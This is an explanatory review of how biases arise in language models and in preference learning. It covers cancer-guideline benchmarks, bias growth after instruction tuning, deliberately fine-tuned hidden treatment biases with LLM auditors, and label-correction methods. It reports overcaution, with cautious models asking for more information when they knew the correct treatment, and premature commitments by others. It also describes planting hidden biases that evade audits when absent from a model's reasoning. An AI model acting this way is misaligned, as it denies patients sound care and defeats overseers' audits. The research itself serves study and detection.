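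*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison of nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026. Its 1,586 questions, based on American cancer guidelines, asked what to do next for a patient. In many of them the right answer was to ask for missing information, such as the result of a genetic test that determines which drug will work. A program marked the answers, and oncologists checked a sample of the marks and agreed with 93.1 per cent of them.

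| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Seven other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a treatment or a referral instead of asking for more information | 27.0% | 33.0% | 5.2–9.0% |
| Unsafe or premature commitments | 20.6% | 20.9% | 4.2–7.7% |
| Correct answers | 30.2% | 15.8% | 23.0–37.2% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made unsafe or premature commitments roughly three to five times as often as the other seven models, but those seven also had a lean. By Zhang and colleagues' count, about 84 per cent of the questions required more information before acting, and the other 16 per cent called for a commitment. If the rates in the table refer to the same questions, the two decisive models committed too often and the seven cautious ones too rarely. GPT-5.5 did best on the questions that required sending a patient to another part of the guidelines, although it got only 14 to 19 per cent of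 them right.

Hesitation also made the cautious models miss some correct answers. Models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but did not adopt it in their final answer in 3.1 to 9.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model. This was most common among the cautious models, which sometimes listed the right treatment and then asked for more information. A model that was cautious on one kind of question was not always cautious on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the seven cautious models and had the highest score on the guideline questions, but in 6.0 per cent of a separate set of 419 colorectal cancer cases it recommended a drug that the reference answer ruled out, a higher rate than any other model's.

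Zhang and colleagues attribute the unsafe commitments to tuning for decisiveness, especially "agentic" tuning, which trains models to carry out tasks on their own. Their best evidence is a comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The later version acted when the guidelines required it to stop in 158 cases, up from 56, and chose a treatment prematurely in 173, up from 48. Its requests for more evidence fell from 155 to 4. The two versions may differ in many other ways, including their pretraining, so the comparison does not show that agentic tuning caused these changes.

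None of these comparisons directly measured low-value care, tests and treatments that do patients little good. Comparing a model's recommendations with a guideline or a tumour board's decisions can show that the model departs from accepted practice, but accepted practice may itself include needless tests. To study language models the way Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied heart attacks, researchers would need to follow the patients for whom a model recommended a test and find out how many benefited.

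### Biases that appear after tuning

To find the source of the omission bias, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the version tuned for chat, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. According to Dolan, the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the pretrained model and Centaur did not. Since Centaur was also fine-tuned, something specific to chat training, rather than fine-tuning in general, must have produced the biases or brought them out.

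Maier, one of the researchers, blames efforts to train the model towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. This explanation would fit the difference between how people decide and how they rate advice. Someone who would act in a dilemma might still rate a chatbot higher for advising against acting, because cautious advice sounds more responsible. A model trained on such ratings would learn more omission bias than one trained on people's own choices. The Llama comparison is consistent with this account but does not test it, because chat training usually combines example answers with preference data and the comparison does not separate the two.

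An earlier study, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), found that other biases grew during instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. The study compared pretrained models with instruction-tuned versions, and the biases it tested included the certainty effect and belief bias.

The certainty effect is a tendency to overvalue a sure thing. For example, many people prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. When both chances are four times as high, many switch to the $3,000, which is now certain, although the 80 per cent chance of $4,000 still has the higher average payout. Belief bias is a tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable.

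The score for each bias is the share of answers that match a target option when the question contains the bias's trigger, minus the share that match when it does not. A score of 1 is the strongest possible bias in the human direction, and 0 is no bias.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci, pretrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
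| DaVinci-002, instruction-tuned | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003, instruction-tuned with RLHF | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, pretrained | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5, instruction-tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral, pretrained | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct, instruction-tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

All these scores rose after tuning. Results were less consistent for the third bias, the decoy effect, which is a tendency to prefer an option once a clearly worse version of it is added to the list. For example, when the decoy favoured the more expensive product, T5's score fell from 0.02 before tuning to −0.18 after it.

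The pretrained models may have scored low because they had no bias, or because they answered too haphazardly for a bias to show. A model that cannot follow an argument will do equally badly on believable and unbelievable conclusions, and so score zero. Instruction tuning could then raise the score just by making the model capable of the task. The same doubt applies to the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 in the moral dilemmas.

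### Swapping the tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining and tuning. They took two pretrained models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and tuned each model on each of the two instruction datasets that went with them. Models tuned on the same dataset should have similar biases if the biases come from the instruction data, while models that share a pretrained base should have similar biases if they come from pretraining.

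The researchers repeated each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. They then measured 32 biases in every model, including the framing effect, loss aversion and status quo bias, and treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space, so that models with similar biases lie close together.

To compare ways of grouping these points, they used the silhouette score. For each model, it is

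(b − w) / max(w, b)

where w is the average distance to other models in the same group and b is the average distance to models in the other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
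| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping by pretrained model worked best, with a statistically significant silhouette score of 0.104. An algorithm that grouped the models by their bias scores alone did no better. But 0.104 is low in absolute terms. Models from different pretrained starting points were only about 12 per cent further apart than models from the same one. When the researchers used scores for individual scenarios instead of one average per bias, the instruction data also had a significant effect, with a silhouette score of 0.034 against 0.066 for pretraining. The experiment supports the claim that pretraining matters more than the choice of instruction data, but the two leave most of the variation between models unexplained.

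After their original tuning, OLMo scored −0.13 on the certainty effect and T5 scored 0.17. On belief bias for valid arguments, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Most of the models kept the direction of their pretrained model even after training on the other model's instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues found the same grouping by pretrained model among versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on two shared datasets.

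Random variation also affected the bias scores, which changed slightly more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test did. Studies that compare one tuned model with one pretrained model may therefore mistake some of this variation for an effect of tuning. Averaging over the three seeds brought the scores closer to those of the original tuned models, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

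The two studies by Itzhak's group are compatible if pretraining gives a model latent tendencies and tuning makes them visible. This is hard to confirm with OLMo because its certainty score was 0.00 before tuning, so the tendency that tuning later brought out could not be seen in its answers. "Pretraining" in this experiment also covers more than the human writing a model learned from, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size, and either could affect their biases.

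The experiment does not show where the omission bias in Llama 3.1 came from. It swapped only instruction-response datasets, but chat training often includes preference data too. Its main result is also about the overall pattern across 32 biases, and a single bias could have a different source. A direct test would be to give several pretrained models the same chat training, then vary the preference data and measure the omission bias each time.

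### Installing a clinical bias

Developers can deliberately create a specific treatment bias through fine-tuning. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, installed three biases in Llama-3.1-8B to test methods for finding hidden flaws. One model learned to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, another to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, and a third to choose low doses for Asian patients.

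For each bias, the researchers generated 1,500 artificial medical questions containing the relevant patient detail and 500 without it. One method trained the model directly on the desired answers. A second method, direct preference optimisation, trained it on pairs of answers, with the biased answer marked as preferred whenever the detail was present. This method doesn't require a separate reward model, and it installed the biases with less damage to the model's medical accuracy.

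One version of the age-bias model chose aggressive treatment in 72 per cent of the test questions with a young patient. Its medical accuracy was 0.82 on a scale where 1 means no change from the original model. The researchers then moved the model part of the way back by averaging its weights with the original ones:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights.

At q = 0.8 the bias was as strong as before, and it fell below the researchers' threshold only at q = 0.6 or less. Medical accuracy recovered towards 0.97 as q fell. A model can therefore have a strong treatment bias and still score nearly as well as the original on ordinary medical questions, so a good score is weak evidence that a model is free of the bias.

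Wang and colleagues also had another language model audit 163 biased models. The auditor saw ten answers from each model, could ask further questions, and had to identify the bias. It did best on race and worst on age, the bias that involved aggressive treatment. The auditor tended to succeed when the biased model mentioned the patient detail behind the bias in its reasoning, so a bias that never appears there is harder to find.

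These experiments show that such biases are possible but not how common they are, because the researchers created the correlations themselves. The biases also depend on who the patient is, but a doctor with an action bias may over-treat every patient equally, and an auditor could not detect that by comparing young patients with old ones.

None of these studies traces over-treatment by a deployed model to doctors' action bias in its training data. GPT-4o's lean towards contacting students could come from its pretraining text, its chat training or the list of options in the prompt. The source of GPT-5.5's premature commitments in cancer care is just as uncertain. A more direct experiment would tune one copy of an open model on records from doctors who test often and another on records from doctors who test rarely, then compare the copies' advice on the same patients. The Glasgow intensive-care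 study did something similar with consultants' grades and much simpler models.

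## Can a bias be told apart from a preference by watching behaviour alone?

A developer cannot tell a bias from a preference by watching behaviour alone. What people do depends on both what they want and how they choose, and the developer has to infer both from the same behaviour.

Suppose patients with a certain kind of headache have a 3 per cent chance of a bleed in the brain. A scan costs 1 unit and finding a bleed is worth 20, so the expected benefit of a scan is 0.6, less than its cost. One doctor orders the scan every time. She may value certainty, so that knowing the answer adds 0.5 for her and brings the total to 1.1. She may overestimate the risk at 6 per cent, which would raise the benefit she expects to 1.2. Or she may scan out of habit, without weighing anything.

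The records look the same in all three cases, but an assistant built to help her should act differently in each. If she values certainty, it should perhaps keep ordering scans. If she overestimates the risk, it should show her the correct figure. If she orders scans out of habit, it should ask whether she still wants to.

### Why any preference fits the behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a value to every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions. The result is a policy π, the full list of what the person does in each situation:

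p(R) = π.

The developer sees a person's behaviour, the policy π, and has to infer the reward function R and the planner p that turns R into π. But every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π. For example, a doctor could want all her patients to go home without a scan and still scan them all out of habit.

Three extreme explanations fit any behaviour.

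| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent to reward | 0 for everything |

On these accounts, the doctor loves scanning and does what she loves, hates scanning and always does what she hates most, or wants nothing at all. Watching her longer would not help tell these apart, because π already includes what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann add that an assistant that makes no assumptions about her planner can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible assistant.

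When several explanations fit, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. If the doctor's policy takes 10,000 characters, every explanation needs roughly that many. The three extreme ones need only a line or two more. A sensible explanation also has to specify how far she overrates each risk and when she acts out of habit, which might bring it to 12,000 characters. A program that selects for short explanations would then choose an extreme one.

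Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the extreme explanations are close to the shortest possible, but only conjecture that sensible ones are longer. They support the conjecture by noting that a description of human bias needs a lot of detail and that people often disagree about what is rational. The proof depends on the programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. They therefore limit the proof to languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code.

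Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of their description, so we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its exact opposite.

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions", and a developer has to build some of them into any system that infers preferences from behaviour.

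### Building in procrastination and false beliefs

One option is to assume that people plan sensibly apart from a few named biases. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to undervalue later rewards that makes people abandon their own plans. In their model, a reward that arrives after a delay d is multiplied by

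1/(1 + kd)

where k sets the strength of the bias. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by $3.44 to $3.23. Someone who plans to wait for the larger sum will change their mind on the thirtieth day.

In the study's main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, although another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. Suppose the café is worth 10 to her and doughnuts 5, and she divides each value by one plus the number of steps to reach it. The nearer branch is three steps away, the other branch four and the café six. At the start, the café is worth 10/7, or about 1.43, and the nearer branch 5/4, or 1.25, so she heads for the café. Four steps later, the doughnuts in front of her are worth 5 and the café, still two steps away, only about 3.3.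 A recommender that recorded only where she ate would learn that she prefers doughnuts. Her route suggests otherwise, because someone who wanted doughnuts all along would have gone to the nearer branch.

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error, and calculates the probability of each given a person's actions. In one test, the person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a café once. The program calculated a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café, while a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts.

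The researchers also asked 50 people, and 54 per cent chose the café. They took this as support for the program, but 27 out of 50 is too close to an even split to show much. Agreement with human judges can't show that an inference is right, because the judges don't know what the person wants either. Evans and colleagues themselves call for other standards.

The program can find only the biases its designers included. If they had included overrated risks and the value of certainty, but not habit, the program would attribute the doctor's habitual choices to one of the other two.

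### Learning the bias from data

A program that assumes the wrong bias can misjudge what a person wants and do harm. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. A program that assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

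Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. They trained a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a plan. Once the network has learned how a person plans, the program can adjust the rewards until the network's plan matches what the person did.

According to the impossibility argument, behaviour alone cannot distinguish a bias from a preference without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and each of the two versions of their method added another assumption. The first version assumed that the developer knows the true rewards for some tasks, and used those tasks to learn a model of how the person plans. The second assumed that people are close to optimal, so it first trained the model to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted the model and the rewards together.

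They tested both on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, planned around temptation, or were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each type also had a noisy version that made random errors. The table gives the reward that a perfect planner would collect by acting on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The columns for people with and without random errors are averages calculated from the study's results.

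| Method | Without random errors | With random errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Assume only random errors | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learn the planner, starting near optimal | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Learn the planner, no starting point | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Learning the planner beat either fixed assumption on average. But a developer who knew only whether the person made random errors, and chose the fixed assumption to match, would have averaged about 86 per cent. The learned planner that started near optimal did no better than that, so its gain over the fixed assumptions came mostly from not needing to know whether the person made random errors. Knowing some of the true rewards added about four percentage points.

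Using a neural network also reduced the reward recovered. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, an exact planner recovered 98 per cent of the reward, compared with 87 per cent for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Better networks might reduce the loss. The experiment included no real people.

The last row of the table demonstrates the impossibility argument in practice. Without the near-optimal starting point, the inferred rewards were almost useless as a guide to what the person wanted, yet this version predicted behaviour best. On new maps, it correctly predicted 72 per cent of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started near optimal. A developer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the version with the worse inferred rewards.

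### When a known bias helps

If the developer knows the bias, biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's preferences than perfectly rational behaviour would. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) demonstrate this in *Human irrationality* with a simulated driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between the same two cars however much they care about speed, so the manoeuvre doesn't show whether they are in a hurry. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed leaves the road to overtake, while one who cares less merges normally.

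Watching the driver with the longest planning horizon removed less than 1 per cent of the uncertainty about which of four possible reward functions was the true one, while watching the driver with the shortest horizon removed about half.

Random error can help for a similar reason. A perfectly reliable person always picks the better of two options, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 3. Under the standard choice formula with β = 1, a person who makes errors picks it 52 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 95 per cent of the time when the gap is 3. Repeated choices therefore reveal the size of the gap, but only if the developer already knows β.

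Assuming the wrong bias can do more harm than making no inference at all. In another of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a short-sighted walker takes a small reward nearby because it doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. A program that assumes only random error infers that the distant reward can't be much better. If four possibilities were equally likely at the start, a program that learned nothing would give the true one a 25 per cent chance, but a program that assumed the wrong bias might become confident in a false one and give the true one only 2 per cent.

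The developer's model of the bias does not have to be exact. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength, or a somewhat different form of short-sightedness from the real one, often worked better than assuming only random error. They simulated all the people in the study, because with real people they would have had no true reward function to check the inferences against.

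### How much error a slightly wrong model causes

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that when actions vary continuously, like the position of a lever, a model of a person can be as close as we like to the truth in every situation and still lead to a reward error of more than half the largest possible (measured by squared distance).

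The proof constructs a hypothetical person whom the developer has seen set the lever to exactly 0.7. This person behaves as the model predicts, except that under one particular reward function they are a billion times more likely to choose a setting within a minute distance of 0.7. That range is so narrow that the model's predictions almost always match the person's behaviour. But the developer's only observation falls inside it, where the predictions are extremely inaccurate, so the developer infers the wrong reward.

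Real biases are unlikely to fit a developer's dataset so perfectly. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition, strong log-concavity, which rules out such sudden jumps. Roughly, once an action has become less likely as a reward rises, it can't become more likely again as the reward rises further. With this condition, and if the data would identify the true reward given a correct model of the person, they prove that

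average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × KL(person, model)

where c measures how strongly the condition holds and the KL term measures how far the person's choices differ from the model's predictions under the true reward. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the reward error.

Ordinary planning can break the condition. Suppose the road on the left leads to a café and, by a long detour, to a restaurant, while the road on the right leads to the restaurant over a bridge that is sometimes closed. Someone with little interest in the restaurant goes left to the café. Someone more interested goes right and risks the bridge. Someone who badly wants the restaurant goes left and takes the detour, because it is safer. Hong and colleagues give a different navigation example in which the condition fails.

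The limit can also be too loose to be useful. For short-sightedness, they bound the KL term by

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |g₁ − g₂| / ((1 − g₁)(1 − g₂))

where g₁ and g₂ are the discount factors that the model assumes and the person uses, meaning the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the bound is 40. If the unknown reward is a single number between 0 and 1, its squared error can never exceed 1, so with c = 1 this guarantees nothing.

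Errors were much smaller in experiments by Hong and colleagues. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a program that assumed near-perfect play could mistake the crash site for the target. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then moved the assumed model of the players step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell as the model improved.

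Hong and colleagues knew where the pad was, and they built each model in the sequence to match the players more closely than the last. A developer watching an ordinary user can't measure how wrong the model is in this sense, because that requires knowing what the user would do given their true reward. The bound and the impossibility argument are therefore compatible. A better model of the person leads to better inferences, but a developer can't tell from behaviour alone which model is better.

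In another experiment, Hong and colleagues simulated players who were still learning the game. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study two types of such learners theoretically. One has no regret, which usually means that its average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero. The other gradually approaches a policy that is optimal apart from random error. For each type, they either prove a guarantee for a method of inferring the reward or show that no such guarantee is possible.

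Assuming that people improve over time is useful for a trainee doctor, because her later decisions should be better evidence of her goals than her early ones. The assumption would not help with an action bias that experience never removes.

### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg et al. (2023) argue that developers often don't notice they face this problem. They call a task an inversion problem if its real goal is to infer a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgement, that the data don't record. The name comes from fields such as sonar, where engineers use the physics of sound in water to work back from an echo to the object that caused it. Developers need a similar theory of how mental states produce behaviour, and more behavioural data can't replace it.

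Kleinberg et al. give the medical example of a program trained to predict what radiologists say about X-rays. They cite evidence that radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. The program learns from the readings of tired radiologists as well as rested ones, and Kleinberg et al. know of no system for automating medical judgements that corrects for this. Most datasets don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

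Baseball's rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but the zone umpires apply is closer to an oval, shorter and wider than the rules require. A program trained on umpires' calls would learn the oval. Anyone can see that this is an error by checking it against the rule book, but there is no such independent standard for what a user wants from a news feed.

Kleinberg et al. suggest comparing behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. Clicking takes little thought, while finishing an article or writing a comment takes more. If people often click on some kind of content but rarely finish it, their clicks are probably a poor guide to what they want. Kleinberg et al., like Agan and colleagues, also recommend asking a sample of users what they want.

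Even the most deliberate behaviour on record may still be biased. Suppose users favour posts from their own group by 6 percentage points when they click, 4 when they read to the end and 2 when they comment, the most deliberate of the three. A fully considered choice might show no preference if the trend continued in a straight line, or a preference of 1.5 points if it flattened out. The data don't include such a choice, so estimating the preference requires a psychological model of how bias changes with deliberation.

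Kleinberg et al. admit that no formal methods yet combine such models with machine learning, but they argue that partial corrections are still worthwhile. They cite search engines, which improved their rankings by correcting for people's tendency to click on whatever is at the top.

### Evidence that can separate the explanations

Later outcomes can show whether the doctor's scans help her patients. Following up her headache patients would reveal that only 3 per cent had a bleed, much as follow-up data revealed missed heart attacks in untested patients. That may be enough for a hospital that only wants to predict bleeds. But outcomes don't show whether she orders scans because she overrates the risk or because she knows the risk and values certainty.

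Randomly changing the context can distinguish between those explanations. Suppose the hospital shows her the true risk on some randomly chosen shifts and doubles what a scan costs her on others.

| Why she scans | Normal shift | True risk shown | Cost doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| She values certainty | Scans | Scans | Stops |
| She overrates the risk | Scans | Stops | Stops |
| Habit | Scans | Scans | Scans |

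The pattern identifies the explanation if the right one is in the table. A planner that ignores all rewards could also produce any of these rows, so the experiment still rests on the assumption that people don't work like that. When she sees the true risk, she might also stop scanning only because she feels watched. Researchers can also change the context by randomising time pressure, as Agan and colleagues did with film choices.

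Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and bets against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want to win money and judge her odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. These opposite goals lead to the same bet. If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could read the code to see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, but would have to be sure what each variable stood for. Nobody can yet read a doctor's reasons from her brain in this way.

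None of this would distinguish a considered wish for certainty from an action bias that makes waiting uncomfortable. Either could add 0.5 to the value of a scan, and the doctor would respond to both experiments in the same way whichever she had. The hospital could show her the risk and the cost on a quiet day and ask which rule she would want for such patients. If she chose not to scan them, the hospital would have good reason to treat her usual behaviour as a bias.

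But reflection doesn't always give a stable answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If the doctor gives one answer on a quiet day and another after a colleague misses a bleed, the hospital has to decide which answer to treat as the doctor's preference.

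## How can biased labels be corrected before and during training?

Developers can correct a bias while they collect labels, or leave the labels as they are and adjust the training. Both approaches need information from outside the labels, such as cases with known answers or a good estimate of how often labellers err in each direction. A few known answers per labeller can be enough if each labeller's bias is simple.

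### Recalibrating annotators' judgements

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, asked people to look at images of white blood cells and estimate the chance that each was a blast cell, a type that can indicate leukaemia. They wanted to correct response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale, and over- or underconfidence, which makes the estimates too extreme or too cautious.

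Each annotator also judged some images with known answers. The researchers used these to fit a correction for that person:

corrected log-odds = slope × stated log-odds + shift

where the log-odds of a chance p are ln(p/(1 − p)). A slope between 0 and 1 makes an overconfident person's answers less extreme. A negative shift lowers the answers of someone who sees blast cells too readily. With a slope of 1 and a shift of −1, a stated chance of 60 per cent becomes 36 per cent and one of 90 per cent becomes 77 per cent. The first image is no longer labelled a blast cell, but the second still is. If the annotator had answered only "yes" to both, the correction could not have separated them.

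In the first experiment, Epping and colleagues analysed the answers of 360 people from a general crowdsourcing site. These people were very overconfident. When they put the chance that a cell was a blast near zero, it was a blast 28 per cent of the time, and when they were almost certain that it was a blast, they were right only 68 per cent of the time. The researchers averaged about 74 judgements per image, labelled an image "blast" if the average was above 50 per cent, and trained image-recognition networks on the labels.

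| | Original judgements | Recalibrated judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, all images | 81.6% | 85.1% |
| Correct labels, blast cells | 80.1% | 94.5% |
| Correct labels, other cells | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| Network's accuracy on new images | 86.0% | 86.9% |

With only five judgements per image, recalibration raised the networks' accuracy from 81.1 to 84.9 per cent. It barely changed individual annotators' accuracy (65.3 per cent before and 65.4 after). The gain came from averaging their answers, because recalibration moved overconfident people's answers towards 50 per cent and so gave them less influence.

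Recalibration also made the errors more one-sided. The original labels had a false-alarm rate of 17 per cent and a miss rate of 20 per cent, but the recalibrated ones had rates of about 24 and 6 per cent. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see an improvement and overlook a new bias towards the label "blast".

### Changing the question

Developers can also try to prevent bias by changing how they ask for judgements. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (2026) that RLHF is partly survey research, because it collects and combines people's opinions. By the standards of survey research, they find current practice weak at establishing what the answers measure, defining whose opinions they represent, and combining and interpreting the answers. They add that companies tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, so the instructions help determine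 the result.

Among other checks, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend randomising how items appear, which helps to detect raters who choose the first acceptable answer to finish quickly. Suppose raters pick the first of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time. If a company always shows the longer answer first, its reward model will learn to score longer answers higher. If the company randomises the order, raters will pick each answer half the time and the bias becomes random error. Randomisation can't remove a preference for flattery this way, because the flattery is part of the answer wherever it appears.

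Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people judge in the way the learning algorithm assumes. Participants compared short paths of a delivery van on a grid. Each move cost a point, a coin earned one, and reaching the destination earned 50. Algorithms that learn from such comparisons usually assume that people prefer the path that scored more points, but people may look ahead to what the van could score afterwards.

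For example, say the van starts five moves from the destination. One three-move path collects two coins and ends eight moves away. Another three-move path collects nothing and ends two moves away. The first has the higher score so far, −1 against −3, but the second can still reach a final score of 45 and the first only 41. A person who chooses the second path is judging sensibly, but an algorithm that counts only the score so far would underestimate how much that person values coins.

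The researchers tried to move people towards one rule or the other by displaying the relevant score, teaching the rule, or rewording the question. They changed "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for the first rule and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for the second. The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the intervention group.

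| Intervention | People per group | Score so far | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the score | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Taught the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Taught the rule, then switched to a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the score worked well, but the developer must already know the true rewards. Teaching also worked, except that people taught the harder, forward-looking rule did not follow it more closely in a new game, and they found it harder to concentrate than people taught the simpler rule. Rewording the question increased agreement with the simpler rule by about 10 points but had no significant effect on agreement with the forward-looking rule.

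The groups were small, with nine or ten people each. The significance tests counted every choice separately, although each person made as many as 50 choices, so they probably overstate the certainty of the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that chatbot raters mostly judge single answers, where these rules differ little. The experiment therefore shows that instructions and wording can change preference data, but not how much they would reduce sycophancy.

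Labels that agree better with the algorithm can also reflect the rater's own opinion less. People taught to count the score so far rated how often they agreed with that rule at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), while those taught to look ahead gave their rule an average of 6.3. Both groups followed their rules about equally consistently. If a company taught raters a rule they only half agreed with, the reward model would learn the company's rule, and the data would not show the raters' doubts.

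### Correcting the loss

A hospital can't ask its doctors to redo ten years of records, but it can change the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The correction by Natarajan and colleagues uses the false-alarm rate a and the miss rate m. Write L₁ for the loss on a patient if the correct label is "treat", and L₀ for the loss if it is "do not treat". The corrected losses are

for a "treat" label: ((1 − a)L₁ − mL₀) / (1 − a − m)

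for a "do not treat" label: ((1 − m)L₀ − aL₁) / (1 − a − m).

To see why this works, take a patient who needs treatment. Doctors label this patient "treat" with chance 1 − m and "do not treat" with chance m. Leaving the division until last, the average corrected loss is

(1 − m)((1 − a)L₁ − mL₀) + m((1 − m)L₀ − aL₁) = (1 − a − m)L₁.

The two L₀ terms cancel, and dividing by 1 − a − m leaves L₁, the loss the correct label would have given. For a patient who doesn't need treatment, the L₁ terms cancel in the same way and leave L₀. Training on the biased labels with this loss therefore minimises the same average loss, over many patients, as training on correct labels.

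Suppose 30 per cent of patients who need no treatment are labelled "treat" (a = 0.30), and 5 per cent of those who need it are labelled "do not treat" (m = 0.05). Before correction, a right prediction has a loss of 0 and a wrong one a loss of 1. After correction, a model that predicts "treat" gets a loss of −0.08 if the label agrees and 1.46 if it doesn't. Its average loss is then 0.30 × (−0.08) + 0.70 × 1.46, or about 1, for patients who need no treatment and 0 for those who do, the same as with correct labels. The correction gives a "do not treat" label about 1.7 times as much influence as a "treat" label, because doctors who over-treat seldom withhold treatment by mistake. As a result, the model recommends treatment when the probability that a patient needs it is above 50 per cent, instead of 31 per cent.

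The same error rates also correct the overall share of patients who need treatment. If doctors label 43 per cent of patients "treat", the true share is

(0.43 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.05) = 0.20.

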